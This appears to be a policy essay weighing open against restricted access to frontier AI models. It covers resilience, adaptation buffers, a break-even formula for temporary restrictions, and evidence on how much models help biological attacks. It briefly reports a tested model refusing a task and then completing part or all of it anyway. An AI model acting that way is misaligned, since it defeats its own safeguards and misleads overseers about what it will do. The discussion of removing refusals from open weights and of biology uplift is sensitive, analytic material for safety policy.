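Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, compare AI to electricity and the internet, and reject the idea that it is a separate, superintelligent species. They would put the main defences against misuse downstream of the model, where the harm would occur, because a request to a model often doesn't contain enough information to determine its purpose. A request for a persuasive email, for example, could be for marketing or fraud, but the recipient's mail filter can check the sender and the links. Narayanan and Kapoor call this approach resilience and contrast it with nonproliferation, which means restricting who can obtain a capability.

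In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, published in May, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) agreed with Kapoor and Narayanan about AI's slow effect on jobs but thought its dangers in biology and computer security justified extraordinary government action. In their reply, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan compare AI with nuclear weapons. Governments could enforce nuclear nonproliferation to some extent because the weapons depend on enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no such physical bottleneck, and rivals can match a new capability within months.

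A government that wanted to keep capabilities scarce would need increasingly broad controls. It would have to license closed models and restrict open ones, and it might end up controlling what researchers can publish. Even then, one discovery that made training much cheaper could make these controls ineffective, and a society that had relied on them would have few other defences.

Their evidence comes mainly from computer security. For years, automated tools have found software flaws at a scale no human could match. One kind, called a fuzzer, feeds a program huge numbers of unusual inputs to see what makes it fail. Anyone could download these tools, yet they came to be used mainly for defence, because defenders paid for much of their development and had better access to the systems being tested. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge, however, that in the early days of the internet 15-year-olds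 could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines.

They also acknowledge that restricting advanced models might help in the short run, and that schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk. But they argue that if restrictions gain only a few months, governments should urgently use that time to strengthen defences.

Supporters of open release who favour resilience over restrictions admit that governments have done little to build it so far. Resilience takes legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, whereas a president acting alone can restrict a company. This weakens their case against restrictions in the near term, because defences that haven't been built can't replace existing restrictions.

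### The power of the gatekeeper

Restrictions also give power to the people who decide on access. LeCun has for years accused the leading AI companies of seeking that power. In a post quoted by Futurism, he accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of lobbying to capture the industry's regulators. He later accused companies like Anthropic of using questionable studies to win rules that would shut out open models, according to The Decoder. Zuckerberg thinks the most dangerous course would be for leading developers to train powerful models and keep them to themselves, since nobody else could then check their power.

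Governments can also misuse control over access. Sacks predicted in November that Democrats would create a federal department to approve models, and that it would lead to a "surveillance and censorship state", according to *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026) on the partisan site Freedom Bunker. Because this is a forecast about his political opponents, it is weaker evidence than the actions of the Trump administration, which he had advised.

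On 12 June the Commerce Department cut off foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic says it had about 90 minutes' warning. It couldn't check its users' citizenship, so it blocked everyone, including American defenders.

Later that month officials approved the first GPT‑5.6 customers one by one. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* notes that the government's new interest in reviewing models followed a public clash with Anthropic over military use of Claude. People could therefore reasonably worry that officials would use safety reviews to punish a company that had displeased them. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reported in October that the administration still hadn't published its framework for models, so outsiders couldn't tell which models it covered.

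These are good reasons to want published rules, a right of appeal and more than one body deciding who gets access, but they don't settle whether access should be restricted at all. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio shares the concern about concentrated power, but he told Fortune (2026) that open models could be even more dangerous than systems like Mythos, because anyone can download and modify them.

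Zuckerberg's plan also depends on a powerful institution. He wants defenders to have more resources than the criminals they keep in check, and he would give the government access to models still in training.

### Whether the argument carries over to biology

Saxe, Baloo and R Street make their case about computers. Most of the advantages they describe are weaker in biology or missing altogether.

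| Defender's task | Computer security | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| Learn from a weakness | The search that finds a flaw can also guide the fix | Knowing how to make a virus worse doesn't provide a treatment |
| Change the target | The owner can rewrite the software | Doctors can't redesign the human body |
| Deliver protection | Users can download a fix in minutes, though many delay | Companies must test and make a vaccine, and each person must receive it |
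| Recover | Owners can often restore data from backups | Survivors may recover, but the dead can't |

The first COVID-19 vaccines were authorised about eleven months after the virus's genome was published. That was extraordinarily fast for a vaccine, but people died of the disease throughout those months. If more defenders had better models, they might design vaccines faster, but they would still need trials, factories and clinics.

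Zuckerberg treats biology separately. In July he said governments and other institutions should coordinate the responsible deployment of advanced models to deal with biological risks, according to the Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer*. In his August essay for Meta, he points out that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades but have rarely done so, perhaps because it pays less than hacking. He still wants developers to reduce the biological risks in their models. He also wants governments to approve new treatments faster and to control the physical production of harmful materials, which he expects to be easier than controlling knowledge.

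He would adjust the strategy if harmful cases began to appear. But that would not recall weights already published, and it would come too late if the first case were a pandemic.

The accelerationists' best reply on biology is that faster treatments would be valuable whether a disease came from an attacker or from nature. But vaccine developers don't need everyone else to have the same model. They could get it through trusted access, provided that the vetting is quick and small laboratories can pass it.

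Kapoor and Narayanan's stronger reply is to act on the physical steps of an attack. They would screen DNA orders better, track access to dangerous materials and ask trusted experts to look for gaps. In this respect, their argument works better for biology than for computer security, because biology has the kind of physical bottleneck that AI lacks.

The case for open release holds only if someone controls the later steps needed to cause harm, such as obtaining synthetic DNA. The Belfer Center warns that DNA screening isn't mandatory across the whole private market in the United States, and that outbreak detection is still too slow. Experts consulted by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) favoured combining screening with access controls on models. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense wants investment in AI for disease surveillance and treatments, and in model safeguards.

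A company that runs a closed model can open its security functions to everyone while keeping its biology functions restricted. Publishing a general model's weights would release both abilities, since anyone with the skill could then remove its refusals. Saxe's argument about computer security could therefore support opening the cyber functions of Astra or Mythos, but it wouldn't justify publishing their weights unless the developer had kept dangerous biology out of the model.

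## The case for temporary restrictions, and how to calculate when they should end

Some people would restrict a new capability at first, use the time to strengthen defences, and then relax the limits. They agree with supporters of restrictions that a sudden release could be dangerous, and with supporters of openness that nobody can keep an AI capability scarce for long. Their proposals range from short delays in publishing weights to a worldwide cut in computing power. Each requires someone to decide when the restriction's benefits no longer outweigh its harms.

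### Adaptation buffers

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, accepts that AI could help terrorists attack a power grid or make a biological weapon, and that society isn't ready for this. But she rejects keeping models with these capabilities from the public indefinitely. She was replying to Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who had proposed to do this by tracking advanced chips, guarding model weights and building safeguards into models.

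Toner's main reason is that matching any given level of AI performance quickly gets cheaper, even as training the best model of the day gets more expensive. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) reports that the computing needed to train OpenAI's GPT‑3 cost at least an estimated $4.6 million in 2020, and that two years later the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that.

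A government can monitor the most advanced models by watching a few companies with enormous data centres. But a terrorist needs only a model good enough for the attack, and each year more people can afford to build or run one. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less uranium every year. Officials would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because soil contains a little uranium.

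Toner therefore treats the delay before a capability spreads as an "adaptation buffer", a limited period in which people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. In computer security, governments could help the operators of critical infrastructure rework their defences and plan for recovery from a major attack. In biology, they could expand DNA screening, stockpile protective equipment and invest in treatments that work against many viruses. She says she isn't an expert in either field and offers these measures only as examples.

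Developers can lengthen the buffer by delaying wide release, which Toner supports for limited periods. Researchers can lengthen it by getting better at predicting what the next models will do. The buffer starts when people can clearly foresee a capability, so an earlier forecast gives defenders more time without restricting anyone. When Toner wrote, she thought the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens.

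She admits that the buffer may be too short. Infrastructure operators may be unable to change their practices in time, or someone may find a technique that suddenly makes models already in public hands much better at hacking. Her argument also covers only misuse, and she is much less confident that society could adapt to AI systems that escape human control.

### Adapting society to a capability

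A buffer is useful only if people use it. Bernardi and colleagues distinguish changing which AI capabilities exist or who can use them from adapting society to the capabilities people have. They compare this to climate policy, where governments can cut emissions, prepare for a warmer climate, or do both.

They divide the path to harm into steps. A developer builds a capability, users gain access to it, someone uses it dangerously, the first harm occurs, and wider damage follows. Access restrictions act before users gain access. Adaptation acts later, as in their examples for an attack on critical infrastructure:

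| Kind of adaptation | Purpose | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | Make a harmful attempt harder or less attractive | International agreements on bringing attackers to justice |
| Defence | Make an attempt less likely to succeed | AI-assisted cyber defence, and networks for sharing information |
| Remedy | Reduce the damage after an attack succeeds | Spare systems, rapid repair plans and compensation |

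Bernardi and colleagues want adaptation to complement restrictions, because neither is enough alone. Safeguards can fail, and some developers won't use them. Restrictions also block good uses, such as disease research. The better society adapts, the fewer of these uses it has to give up.

Society may not adapt by itself while a model is restricted. Pedestrian deaths in Britain fell partly because the authorities introduced speed limits and ran road safety campaigns, not just because people took more care. Similarly, a developer could hold back a model for a year and find that power companies had done nothing to improve their defences.

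### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, agrees with accelerationists that technology has done people a great deal of good, but he wants to speed up protective technologies in particular. He calls this defensive acceleration, or d/acc. The "d" also stands for decentralised and democratic.

In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) imagines an outbreak in 2042. Pocket devices detect the virus in the air, and most buildings already have good ventilation and filters. The outbreak ends within two months because enough people wear masks or stay at home when they test positive. Most of these defences would work against any airborne virus, wherever it came from, and they don't require anyone to know who is dangerous.

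He wants defences to be decentralised because he distrusts protectors. Where attack is easier than defence, he expects either a constant risk of catastrophe or a protector who takes charge and never leaves. This is a problem for temporary restrictions, because whoever controls access has a reason to keep control until defences improve.

Buterin nevertheless accepts that a temporary restriction might be necessary. He would start with legal liability, including for the owners of equipment that an AI hacks and uses to cause a catastrophe, which would give them a strong reason to secure their systems in advance. If liability weren't enough, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for one or two years. This might involve letting industrial AI chips run only if three international bodies approved them every week. Each approval would cover every chip, so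 the bodies couldn't make exceptions for particular users.

That pause is meant for AI systems close to superintelligence and would be far more drastic than limiting who may use Mythos. But Buterin thinks a year of work in "wartime mode" could easily be worth a hundred years of complacency, and that reasoning also applies to smaller restrictions. The length of a restriction may therefore matter less than how hard defenders work while it lasts.

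Some investors have taken up defensive acceleration. According to 80,000 Hours, the startup incubator Entrepreneur First launched a programme inspired by Buterin's original essay on the idea.

### How resilience changes what is safe to release

Someone also has to judge which models can be released while defences are still improving. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), of the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, propose several tiers of access in *Beyond the Binary*. Most models could remain openly available. If a more dangerous model had clear scientific value, approved researchers could download it under rules like those UK Biobank uses to protect medical data. Others could work with the model in a controlled environment without getting the weights. Özcan and colleagues would withhold a model altogether if no tier were safe.

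A model's tier could change. The Centre for Future Generations' *Can open-weight models ever be safe* recommends judging whether a model is safe to release "under current conditions" and, if it isn't, what safeguards would make it safe. *Beyond the Binary* also acknowledges that future models might be too capable for any open tier. A temporary restriction on those models could become permanent.

Another framework makes the role of outside defences more explicit. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, wrote it for Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer of open-weight models. They assess a release on four dimensions:

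| Letter | Dimension | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| E | Deployment environment | Where people use the model, and under what rules and oversight |
| T | Threat source | Who or what could cause harm, from malicious users to human error or faults in the model |
| C | Enabling capability | What the model can do that makes a particular harm possible, with no additional safeguards in place |
| R | Societal resilience | How well a society can withstand and recover from harm caused by AI |

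A model poses an unacceptable risk when E, T and C together exceed the threshold of what R can absorb. The same model could therefore be too dangerous to publish this year but acceptable in three years, for example if DNA suppliers start checking every order in the meantime. The threshold can also fall if defences deteriorate.

Publishing the weights increases the first three dimensions. People can run the model without oversight, every kind of attacker gets it at once, and a skilled team can retrain it to be more dangerous than the released version. Tse and colleagues would therefore consider an open-weight model dangerous at a lower level of capability than a closed one. But they also think open weights can increase resilience, because defenders can adapt the model and run it on their own machines. The overall effect depends on whether defences improve and spread faster than capabilities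 improve and reach attackers.

One proposal sorts models into three zones. Developers can publish green models openly, should release yellow ones in stages or to limited groups, and should hold back red ones. Z.AI followed the yellow approach with GLM‑5.3. Vetted security partners tested the model first, more users then gained access through a service, and Z.AI published the weights last. This account comes from Z.AI, so although it shows that a developer can release a model this way, it is weak evidence about whether anyone became safer.

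It is difficult to decide whose resilience counts. Tse and colleagues refer to the resilience of "the receiving society", but published weights become available to every society at once. A country with excellent DNA screening could still suffer a pandemic that began with an order to a supplier elsewhere that doesn't screen. For biological risks, developers would have to consider the world's weakest defences as well as their own country's.

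The four dimensions also have no common unit, so nobody can subtract R from the other three. Tse and colleagues recommend an overall judgement. A formula can make that judgement easier to check, and people in all three camps can use one.

### A formula for the break-even point

The expected harm each year is:

**Yearly harm = A × u × (1 − s) × L**

- A is the number of serious attempts each year.
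- u is the chance that an attempt gets as far as the outside defence, such as DNA screening or a patched network.
- s is the share of those attempts that the defence stops.
- L is the average loss when an attempt succeeds.

A restriction is meant to lower u. Deterring attackers lowers A, better screening or patching raises s, and faster recovery lowers L. A restriction pays if the harm under open access, minus the harm under restriction, is greater than its yearly cost, C. (This C is a cost and has nothing to do with the C for capability in Tse and colleagues' framework.)

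The cost includes delayed research, blocked legitimate work, vetting users and enforcement, which can be expensive. In their reply for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan point out that nuclear nonproliferation has taken an international agency, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. L and C must be in the same unit, but it doesn't have to be money. Someone who thinks restrictions delay cures could measure both in lives.

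As an invented example, suppose there are 10 serious attempts a year, and u is 0.03 under open access and 0.01 under restriction. The restriction costs $2 billion a year, and a successful attack costs $100 billion.

| Share stopped (s) | Yearly harm, open | Yearly harm, restricted | Harm prevented | Is the restriction worth $2bn? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $15bn | $5bn | $10bn | Yes |
| 80% | $6bn | $2bn | $4bn | Yes |
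| 90% | $3bn | $1bn | $2bn | It breaks even |
| 95% | $1.5bn | $0.5bn | $1bn | No |

The restriction is no longer worth its cost once the defence stops more than 90% of the attempts that reach it. If a successful attack would cost $1 trillion instead, the restriction is worth keeping until the defence stops 99%. Better defences can therefore justify lifting restrictions on some capabilities well before others. Most software flaws are closer to the first case, while a pandemic could cost far more than $1 trillion.

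The general rule is:

**Break-even s = 1 − C ÷ (A × (u open − u restricted) × L)**

The amount in the large brackets is the harm the restriction would prevent each year if there were no outside defence, which is $20 billion in the example. The restriction costs a tenth of that, so it is worth keeping only while more than a tenth of attempts get through the defence.

The three camps would put different numbers into the formula. Supporters of lasting restrictions think L could be enormous and that s will never be high enough. Supporters of open release think the restriction hardly changes u, because attackers have other models, and that C is larger than defenders of the restriction admit. Supporters of temporary restrictions expect the numbers to change.

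A restriction can also stop being worth its cost because it no longer works. Suppose open-weight models improve until u under restriction rises from 0.01 to 0.025, close to the 0.03 under open access. With a loss of $100 billion, the restriction would then prevent at most $5 billion a year, and it would no longer be worth its cost once s passed 60%. If the gap in u fell below 0.002, the restriction would not be worth its cost however weak the defences were, and it would be right to end it even though the danger remained. How soon this happens depends on how quickly open-weight models catch up.

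Developers might also make an open model less useful to attackers by filtering its training data. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* suggests that much dangerous biological knowledge comes from particular documents, which a developer might be able to leave out without harming the model's general ability. The company, which publishes open-weight models, calls this an open research question. Tse and colleagues cite studies in which models trained on filtered data resisted harmful retraining much better than models that developers had tried to make safe after training. But a user could still give the model the missing information, for example by connecting it to a search tool.

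If filtering worked, it would lower u under open access and make a restriction less valuable. Filtering looks more promising for biology than for computer security, where attacking a program takes largely the same knowledge as writing and repairing one.

### When open access improves the defences

The example so far uses the same s with and without the restriction. Saxe and Zuckerberg would object that defenders do better when all of them have the best models. If they are right, s is higher under open access.

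In the example, an attempt is three times as likely to reach the outside defence under open access. Leaving C aside, open access must therefore cut the share of those attempts that get through to less than a third of the share under restriction. If defences stop 70% of attempts under restriction, open access would have to raise that to more than 90%, so that less than 10% get through instead of 30%.

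Open access is easier to justify once the cost of the restriction is counted. If a successful attempt would cause a $100 billion loss, restricting access costs $3 billion in expected harm plus $2 billion for the restriction itself. Open access would be better if fewer than about 17% of attempts succeeded.

This might be possible in computer security if many defenders lack good tools and would quickly act on what a better model found. It is less likely if trusted access has already reached the defenders who matter most, because opening the model to everyone else would add little to s. Wider access would also do little to improve DNA screening, which depends mainly on whether suppliers check their orders.

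Open access could also weaken defences. A model might help attackers avoid detection or disguise a DNA order, as supporters of restrictions fear. If open access reduced s from 90% to 80%, yearly harm under open access would be $6 billion instead of $3 billion. The restriction would then prevent $5 billion of harm a year, well above its $2 billion cost.

### What a few months can buy

The value of a temporary restriction depends on how much defenders can do before it ends. Suppose it buys T months, and owners fix half of the remaining exposed systems every h months. The share fixed by the end is:

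**Share fixed = 1 − 2^(−T/h)**

| Time bought (T) | Half fixed every 2 months | Half fixed every 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 75% | 21% |
| 8 months | 94% | 37% |
| 12 months | 98% | 50% |

A four-month delay would help the faster group a lot but the slower group only a little. The faster group would need less than seven months to fix 90% of its systems, while the slower group would need more than three years. Real owners differ at least this much, and measured patching times show which group most of them resemble.

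The share of systems fixed depends only on the ratio of T to h. Repairing systems twice as fast therefore achieves as much as doubling the length of the restriction, without further delaying access to the model. This is a good reason to spend money on the slowest owners, such as water companies and small hospitals, during any restriction. A forecast six months earlier would also help, because the slower group would have ten months and could fix 44% of its systems instead of 21%. However, nobody can install a fix for a flaw that hasn't been found, so owners would have to use the extra time to replace old equipment, prepare backups and train staff.

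The share of systems fixed isn't the same as s. An attacker's chance of breaking into one particular bank depends on whether that bank has installed the fix. But a criminal who will attack any hospital can search for those without it. Fixing 90% of hospitals would therefore stop far fewer than 90% of such attacks, though it would still limit how many hospitals the criminal could hit.

The formula also assumes a single batch of exposed systems. If new models revealed serious flaws in another batch every four months, the slower group would fix only about a fifth of each batch before the next arrived. Developers might then keep extending temporary restrictions without defenders ever catching up.

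Biological defences often improve in steps, because a vaccine factory or a screening law gives no protection until it opens or takes effect. If a factory takes three years to build, a one-year restriction will end before it opens, though the restriction could still help if it led people to start building sooner. People planning a restriction would have to compare its likely length with the time each biological defence takes to build.

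### Working with guesses

Nobody knows most of the numbers in these formulas. In biology, researchers can't safely test a complete attack to measure u, and there have been too few serious attempts to estimate A or L with confidence. An error can reverse the answer. If the true gap in u were 0.002 instead of 0.02, the restriction in the $100 billion example would prevent at most $2 billion in losses a year, and would break even only if there were no outside defences.

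Resilience is also hard to measure. In *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025) suggest assessing each country with indicators such as how quickly people install patches, how much medicine the country has stockpiled and whether suppliers screen DNA orders. When they tried the method on Australia with public data, they found some room for improvement, including in screening purchases of chemical and biological materials and making government agencies follow good security practice. But with no agreed standard and no comparable scores for other countries, they couldn't say whether Australia's defences were adequate.

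Many of the sources Gandhi and colleagues used were rankings, which show whether Australia does better than other countries but not whether it could stop an attack. They also couldn't find a cybersecurity index with useful detail. Their assessment covers a single point in time, but deciding whether to end a restriction would require repeated measurements.

A break-even figure based on guesses is imprecise, but people already make the same guesses when they decide without a formula. A company that restricts a model is assuming that the harm prevented outweighs the benefits lost. Writing down a range for each number would let critics see which assumption affects the result most. Exact figures are unnecessary if the restriction is justified across the whole plausible range, but if the answer depends on one uncertain number, researchers know to measure that number next.

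Developers can't always wait for better measurements. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may entrench measures that don't work if they act too early, but may leave society vulnerable if they wait for conclusive evidence. A temporary restriction is meant to avoid both mistakes, and it succeeds only if someone reconsiders it when the evidence improves.

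### Who ends a temporary restriction

Temporary rules often outlast the reasons for them. Officials may be blamed if an attack follows the end of a restriction, but they are unlikely to be blamed if keeping it delays a treatment. Developers that sell vetted access may also lose money when everyone gets the same functions. A restriction can also continue simply because nobody is responsible for ending it.

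So far, developers have relaxed some of their limits fairly quickly. Anthropic released a public version of a Mythos-class model within three months, and organisations can now apply for the fuller version. But most of these changes replaced one kind of restriction with another. OpenAI released Astra after deciding that its own safeguards were good enough. A developer basing that decision on outside defences would also have to consider, for example, whether hospitals had patched their systems.

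Some developers and researchers have begun to specify what should happen before access widens. Thinking Machines comes closest to setting conditions for ending restrictions. It would first offer a model to a limited group through a monitored service, then open that service to the public, and finally publish the weights. Each step would depend on the evidence about the model and on whether outside defences were ready. The company accepts that a model it holds back today may become safe to release as defences improve.

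Thinking Machines says it hasn't settled what evidence should justify each step of its plan, how to measure readiness or what should halt the process, but it promises a more detailed framework. Özcan and colleagues want "concrete, testable safety criteria" for release but don't set any thresholds. Tse and colleagues ask developers to review their thresholds periodically, but they don't say how much resilience is enough or who must act once a society has reached it.

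Thinking Machines used a more definite test for its Inkling models. It retrained them to comply with harmful requests and compared them with existing open-weight models. The retrained versions gave no more help with dangerous tasks than the existing models did, so the company published the weights. Other developers could use the same comparison and lift a restriction when an equally capable model is freely available.

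Making the comparison is easier than estimating s, but if every developer releases a model only slightly more dangerous than the last one, each release can pass while the total risk keeps growing. Tse and colleagues warn about this and recommend looking at the cumulative trend.

A complete exit condition would name a measurement, a threshold, a date for checking it and a person or body with the power to act. In the invented $100 billion example, a developer might promise to open a cyber function once independent tests showed that defences stopped more than 90% of realistic attacks. The restriction could also expire on a fixed date unless an outside panel voted to renew it, so anyone who wanted to keep it would have to make their case again.

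The threshold for publishing weights should be higher than the one for opening a function on a company's own service. Nobody can recall published weights, so s would have to stay above the break-even point for as long as the model was still useful to an attacker.

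## How much AI models add to a biological attack

Stronger defences matter to the decision about biology restrictions only if the models help attackers. This help is called uplift, the increase in a person's chance of completing a harmful task from using a model. If uplift is close to zero, a restriction achieves little, regardless of how many orders DNA suppliers check.

The evidence conflicts on how much AI models would help an attacker. The best models now outscore professional virologists on written tests. But in the largest laboratory trial, novices with chat models such as ChatGPT completed the work no more often than novices with only the internet. That trial used models from mid-2025, and nobody appears to have published a comparable trial of 2026 models.

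### From intent to release

A biological attack has five broad stages:

1. Intent: someone decides to cause mass harm.
2. Knowledge: they choose an agent and learn how to make it.
3. Materials: they obtain genetic material, equipment and supplies.
4. Production: they make a working agent, and enough of it.
5. Release: they expose people to it.

Chat models mainly supply knowledge, but they can also answer questions later on, when something has gone wrong in the laboratory.

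David Manheim, founder of the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, told Transformer that most people don't want to commit terrorism, and the few who do seldom have deep biological expertise. Amodei fears that a powerful model would give that expertise to malicious but otherwise average people.

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, had the intent, plenty of money and some members with scientific training. In 1995 it released sarin, a chemical weapon, on three Tokyo commuter lines, killing 13 people and injuring thousands, according to The Irish Times. The cult had also tried to make biological weapons. In 1993 its members sprayed anthrax bacteria from a building in Tokyo, but the bacteria were a harmless strain used in vaccines, and no illnesses were known to result. Money and training weren't enough for the biological attack to succeed, though a knowledgeable adviser might have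 noticed some of the cult's mistakes.

The number of steps needed to build a bioweapon also makes an attack less likely to succeed. In *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, Olvera calculates that someone with a 50% chance at each of seven steps has less than a 1% chance of completing them all. She concludes that help with a few steps leaves the overall odds extremely low. If a model made one of the seven steps certain to succeed, the overall chance would only double, to 1.6%. But if it raised the chance at every step from 50% to 60%, the overall chance would more than triple, to 2.8%. A model that helps slightly with every step may therefore add more risk than one that helps greatly with planning alone.

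### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether chat models help people with practical laboratory work. Their organisation, Active Site, recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks' practical experience of the main techniques. It randomly assigned 77 of them to use chat models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone.

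The trial ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, with 39 four-hour sessions. The tasks modelled how a laboratory makes a virus from a known genetic sequence, but used a harmless virus of a kind common in gene therapy. Participants first practised measuring small amounts of liquid. They then had three core tasks, which were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus, and a further task of measuring RNA. They worked alone, with goals but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

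The models ran without their usual safety classifiers, so blocked answers can't explain a poor result. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, helped fund the trial, but Hong and colleagues say funders had no authority over its design.

| Measure | With chat models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
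| Grew the cells successfully | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Grew the cells, among people who attended nearly every session | 79.7% | 62.5% |
| Core completion that experts and skilled forecasters had predicted | 27.0% | 12.0% |

On the main measure, one more person succeeded in the internet group than in the group with chat models. But the people with chat models showed signs of an advantage elsewhere. They grew cells successfully about six days sooner, and more of them got through 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

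Hong and colleagues then combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that a novice with chat models was 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Chat models could therefore moderately reduce a novice's chance of success or more than double it. The estimated probability of any benefit was 85.5%. These estimates deserve less weight than the main result because the researchers added the analysis after so few people had finished.

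### What the trial could have missed

The trial was large enough to detect the effect its designers expected. They had assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the chat-model group would complete the core tasks, but only about 6% of people did. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* points out that, with so few successes, one or two lucky participants could change the result. A trial with this success rate would have had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The result is good evidence against a very large effect in mid-2025, but it provides little evidence for or against a doubling.

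The trial also left out several parts of an attack, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and participants did the tasks separately instead of as one project. It didn't test whether models help trained biologists, who might get more from them. Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, wrote about its lessons for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems. He expects trials with teams of experts to be much harder to run, because experts are harder to recruit and success at new research is harder to define.

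### What the newer models can do on paper

Developers have to rate new models without waiting for another trial. OpenAI rates a model "High" for biology when it could meaningfully help novices with basic relevant training create biological or chemical threats, according to a definition that BGR quotes. GPT‑Rosalind‑6, a life-science model that OpenAI released to approved organisations on 30 October 2026, has this rating.

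GPT‑Rosalind‑6 shows unusually directly what a restriction holds back. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) explains that it has the same weights as GPT‑6 Astra, the public model. It differs only in what it will answer and who may use it. On a test of knowledge relevant to biological risk, Astra refused 29.2% of the questions and answered 63.3% correctly, while GPT‑Rosalind‑6 refused 9.4% and answered 78.3% correctly. Astra's extra refusals therefore lowered its score on a written test by about 15 percentage points, and the public could still get most of the knowledge from it. The classifiers around OpenAI's public service might block more of that knowledge.

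OpenAI also counts every refusal as a correct answer to estimate the ability that refusals hide. GPT‑Rosalind‑6 then scores 85.0%, above the 80% that OpenAI treats as a sign of High capability, and it passes three of OpenAI's four tests for that level. OpenAI acknowledges that these tests measure particular abilities and don't fully assess whether a model could cause biological harm.

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB‑1 for help with known kinds and CB‑2 for help with novel ones. In its June system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the company judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers but had not crossed CB‑2.

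These ratings are partly precautionary, so a rating of High isn't evidence that a novice has succeeded with a model's help. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google strengthened their safeguards in 2025 because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific background, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*.

Outside testers have mostly used written questions too. SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions about fixing experiments that have gone wrong. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports that in 2025 the leading model scored 43.8%, while virologists answering questions in their own specialities averaged 22.1%. In April 2026 SecureBio tested an unreleased version of GPT‑5.5, which scored 52.0% and beat every expert who had taken the test.

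SecureBio later tested GPT‑6 Astra on World Class Bio, a set of 96 questions on biology that only a handful of specialists know. OpenAI first published a score of 61.6%, then corrected it to 59.2% because Astra, unlike the models it was compared with, had been able to search the web. GPT‑5.5 had scored 53.2%, but GPT‑5.2 Pro, an older model, had scored 63.2% on the questions it didn't refuse, so Astra's result isn't clear evidence of a large improvement.

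Three SecureBio biologists also spent about 22 hours questioning the GPT‑5.5 versions. The model usually discussed dangerous topics in general terms and withheld practical details. The testers thought this probably made it less useful to novices, but that it could still help experienced people find the bottlenecks in a project and use specialised design tools. When one tester described a set of samples and a research aim, the model proposed experiments that largely matched a study the scientists had done but not published.

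SecureBio didn't systematically test whether a determined user could get round the refusals. In some automated tests, the model refused and then completed part or all of the task anyway. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* also covers a version of that model without refusals, which makes it easier to separate the model's abilities from the effect of its refusals.

Other experts have had more alarming conversations. Relman told the New York Times that one chatbot described how to make a known pathogen resist treatment, pointed out a weakness in a major transit system, and answered questions he hadn't thought to ask (SFist, *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons*, 2026). Google, OpenAI and Anthropic replied that the answers reflected public information and wouldn't enable real harm. Relman can judge whether an answer is plausible, but neither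 he nor the companies can show from a conversation whether a novice could carry it out.

### Why the tests and the trial disagree

One explanation is that written tests overstate how much models help in practice. Virologists average about 22% on the Virology Capabilities Test yet run working laboratories, so a high score evidently isn't necessary for laboratory work. The trial suggests that access to a high-scoring model isn't enough for it either. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist at the University of Michigan, told Hindustan Times that introducing genetic material into cells doesn't simply produce a virus. A scientist has to work out why a delicate experiment failed, which textbooks alone can't teach.

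Scores also fall when tests resemble real research more closely. *LABBench2* (2026) describes a revised biology test in which models write their own answers and often have to find information in files or databases. Accuracy was 26% to 46% lower than on an earlier version, depending on the model.

People also fail to get everything out of a model. Researchers at Scale AI gave novices several sets of biology questions, and those with chat models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. That is a far larger effect than Hong and colleagues found in the laboratory. But the assisted novices scored only 28% on the virology test, which requires no laboratory work. The latest models scored about twice as high by themselves, at 55% to 61%, according to Hindustan Times. SecureBio's lower figure for GPT‑5.5 suggests that the newspaper's scores come from a different version of the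 test.

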